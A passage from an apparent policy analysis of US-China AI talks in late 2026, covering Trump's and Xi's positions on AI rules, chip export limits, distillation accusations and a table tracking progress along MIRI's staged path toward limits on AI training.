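Both September texts set the next exchange in the AI dialogue for November. On 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He still described the incident channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

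By 5 December, neither government seemed to have announced that the session had taken place. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention it, and Bessent does not refer to it in Reuters' report of his interview the day after. China's commerce ministry had announced the September session within days, so if officials had held another formal session in November, at least one government would probably have said so.

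The two governments may have met quietly, or decided that the leaders' own conversation counted as the exchange. Neither has announced any results, shared testing methods, definition of an incident or date for another round. One missed month matters little in diplomacy, but this was the first deadline they had set themselves on AI, and it required only another conversation.

### Trump and Xi on rules for AI

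On the day he endorsed minimum guardrails, Trump also told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", according to White House press pool reports quoted in IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). He added that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management.

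Other news agencies reported that he opposed "globalist" regulation, as in Europa Press' *Trump rechaza cualquier "regulación globalista" sobre la IA* (2026) and Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026). "Robust" and "globalist" sound similar enough that somebody may have misheard him. The difference matters somewhat, because a president who opposes all robust regulation would reject strong rules at home too, while one who opposes only "globalist" regulation might accept a deal he had made with Xi himself. A halt treaty would almost certainly count as both robust and "globalist" regulation.

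Trump has given two reasons for his opposition. He thinks the danger is small, and has called fears that AI threatens humanity a "hoax". He also thinks winning is extremely valuable, and told the UN in September that whoever wins superintelligence, in his sense of the word, wins. In the payoff example, a leader who puts the chance of catastrophe below about 9% does better by racing even if the rival halts. Judging by his public statements, Trump puts it well below that. The more a leader values winning, the greater the danger has to be before he prefers a halt.

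The public is more worried than he is. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken shortly before Xi's visit, 55% of Americans thought it would be good to slow AI development.

Xi wants more international rules on AI than Trump does, but both want AI development to continue. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presented their approaches as contrasting, and they do contrast in tone. Xi called in July for shared rules and technical standards, and he asked for coordination at both autumn meetings. But he has not publicly proposed a limit on training or offered to stop Chinese companies. At APEC he called the digital economy and AI "the engines of innovation-driven growth" and urged other governments to use AI to upgrade their industries.

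### Chips and copied models

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department placed new limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Such renting is one of the loopholes that McGuire wanted to close before any serious negotiation, so Washington is following part of his advice while also holding the talks.

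Bessent said Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip that Chinese companies could buy with a licence, and that they had ordered few because China was trying to develop its own. If he is right, easier access to American chips may be a weaker incentive to join a treaty than its drafters hope. Chinese companies might still want chips better than the H200, but Washington has not offered them.

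The Shenzhen meeting went ahead despite the new limits, whereas in 2024 Beijing suspended nuclear talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chips, and that the two sides might start with it to build trust.

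The United States also accuses Chinese companies of copying its models. On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use by competitors. In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended it as standard practice. According to Reuters, one US official said Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

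The accusation could weaken the case against an American pause. If Chinese companies depend heavily on copying American models, they would slow down once there were no better models to copy, and might take longer to overtake the United States than the usual estimates suggest. But the dispute also makes inspections harder to accept, because American officials who believe that Chinese companies already copy models from the outside will be reluctant to let Chinese inspectors into the data centres where American companies build them.

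Bessent praised the military understanding and, in the same interview, said American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He saw no conflict between the two positions, and a promise about military decisions may be compatible with keeping the lead. But a halt would require the United States to stop extending that lead.

### Progress along MIRI's staged path

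The early steps in MIRI's staged path ask little of either government, so they are a low standard for measuring the year's results.

| Step | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Joint declaration on AI | None. The governments published separate texts |
| Promise not to be first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | None announced |
| Secure channels between senior officials | Agreed for incidents, with no public sign that the channel is working |
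| Yearly confidential reports on the most consequential AI systems | None announced |
| Warnings of large training runs | None announced |
| Negotiations on limits and tests of verification | None announced |
| Binding limits on training, chips or research | None |

The two governments have therefore taken part of one early step. They have not agreed to any training threshold, chip register or inspections, and the dialogue's stated purpose is only to exchange views. This fits Gewirtz and Sheehan's judgement that the two countries have plenty to discuss but are not ready to slow down.

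The American account of the May meeting did not mention AI, but four months later both governments had put a dialogue and an incident channel in writing, which an optimist could see as progress. Officials could make the channel more useful without a new summit. They could define what counts as an incident, then add advance notice of very large training runs, which is MIRI's next step. Advance notice would test Trump's position, because American companies would have to let their government tell Beijing what they were about to build.

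The Miami meeting is the next opportunity, but Trump and Xi will also have to deal with unfinished tariff cuts and a trade truce that expires on 10 January. Bessent said he was approaching it with "a very realistic point of view".

No official in either government seems to have responded publicly to any of the four blueprints by name. Bessent was responding to the general idea of a pause when he said in September that it was impossible because China would not join. So was the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, when he said the country did not need a moratorium because it would "lose the race to China". Trump's remarks at APEC were broad enough to rule out every blueprint, but he did not say which terms he would find hardest to accept. Beijing has not said whether it would accept foreign inspectors in its data centres or a veto shared with Washington, and there is no public sign that any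 American official has asked.
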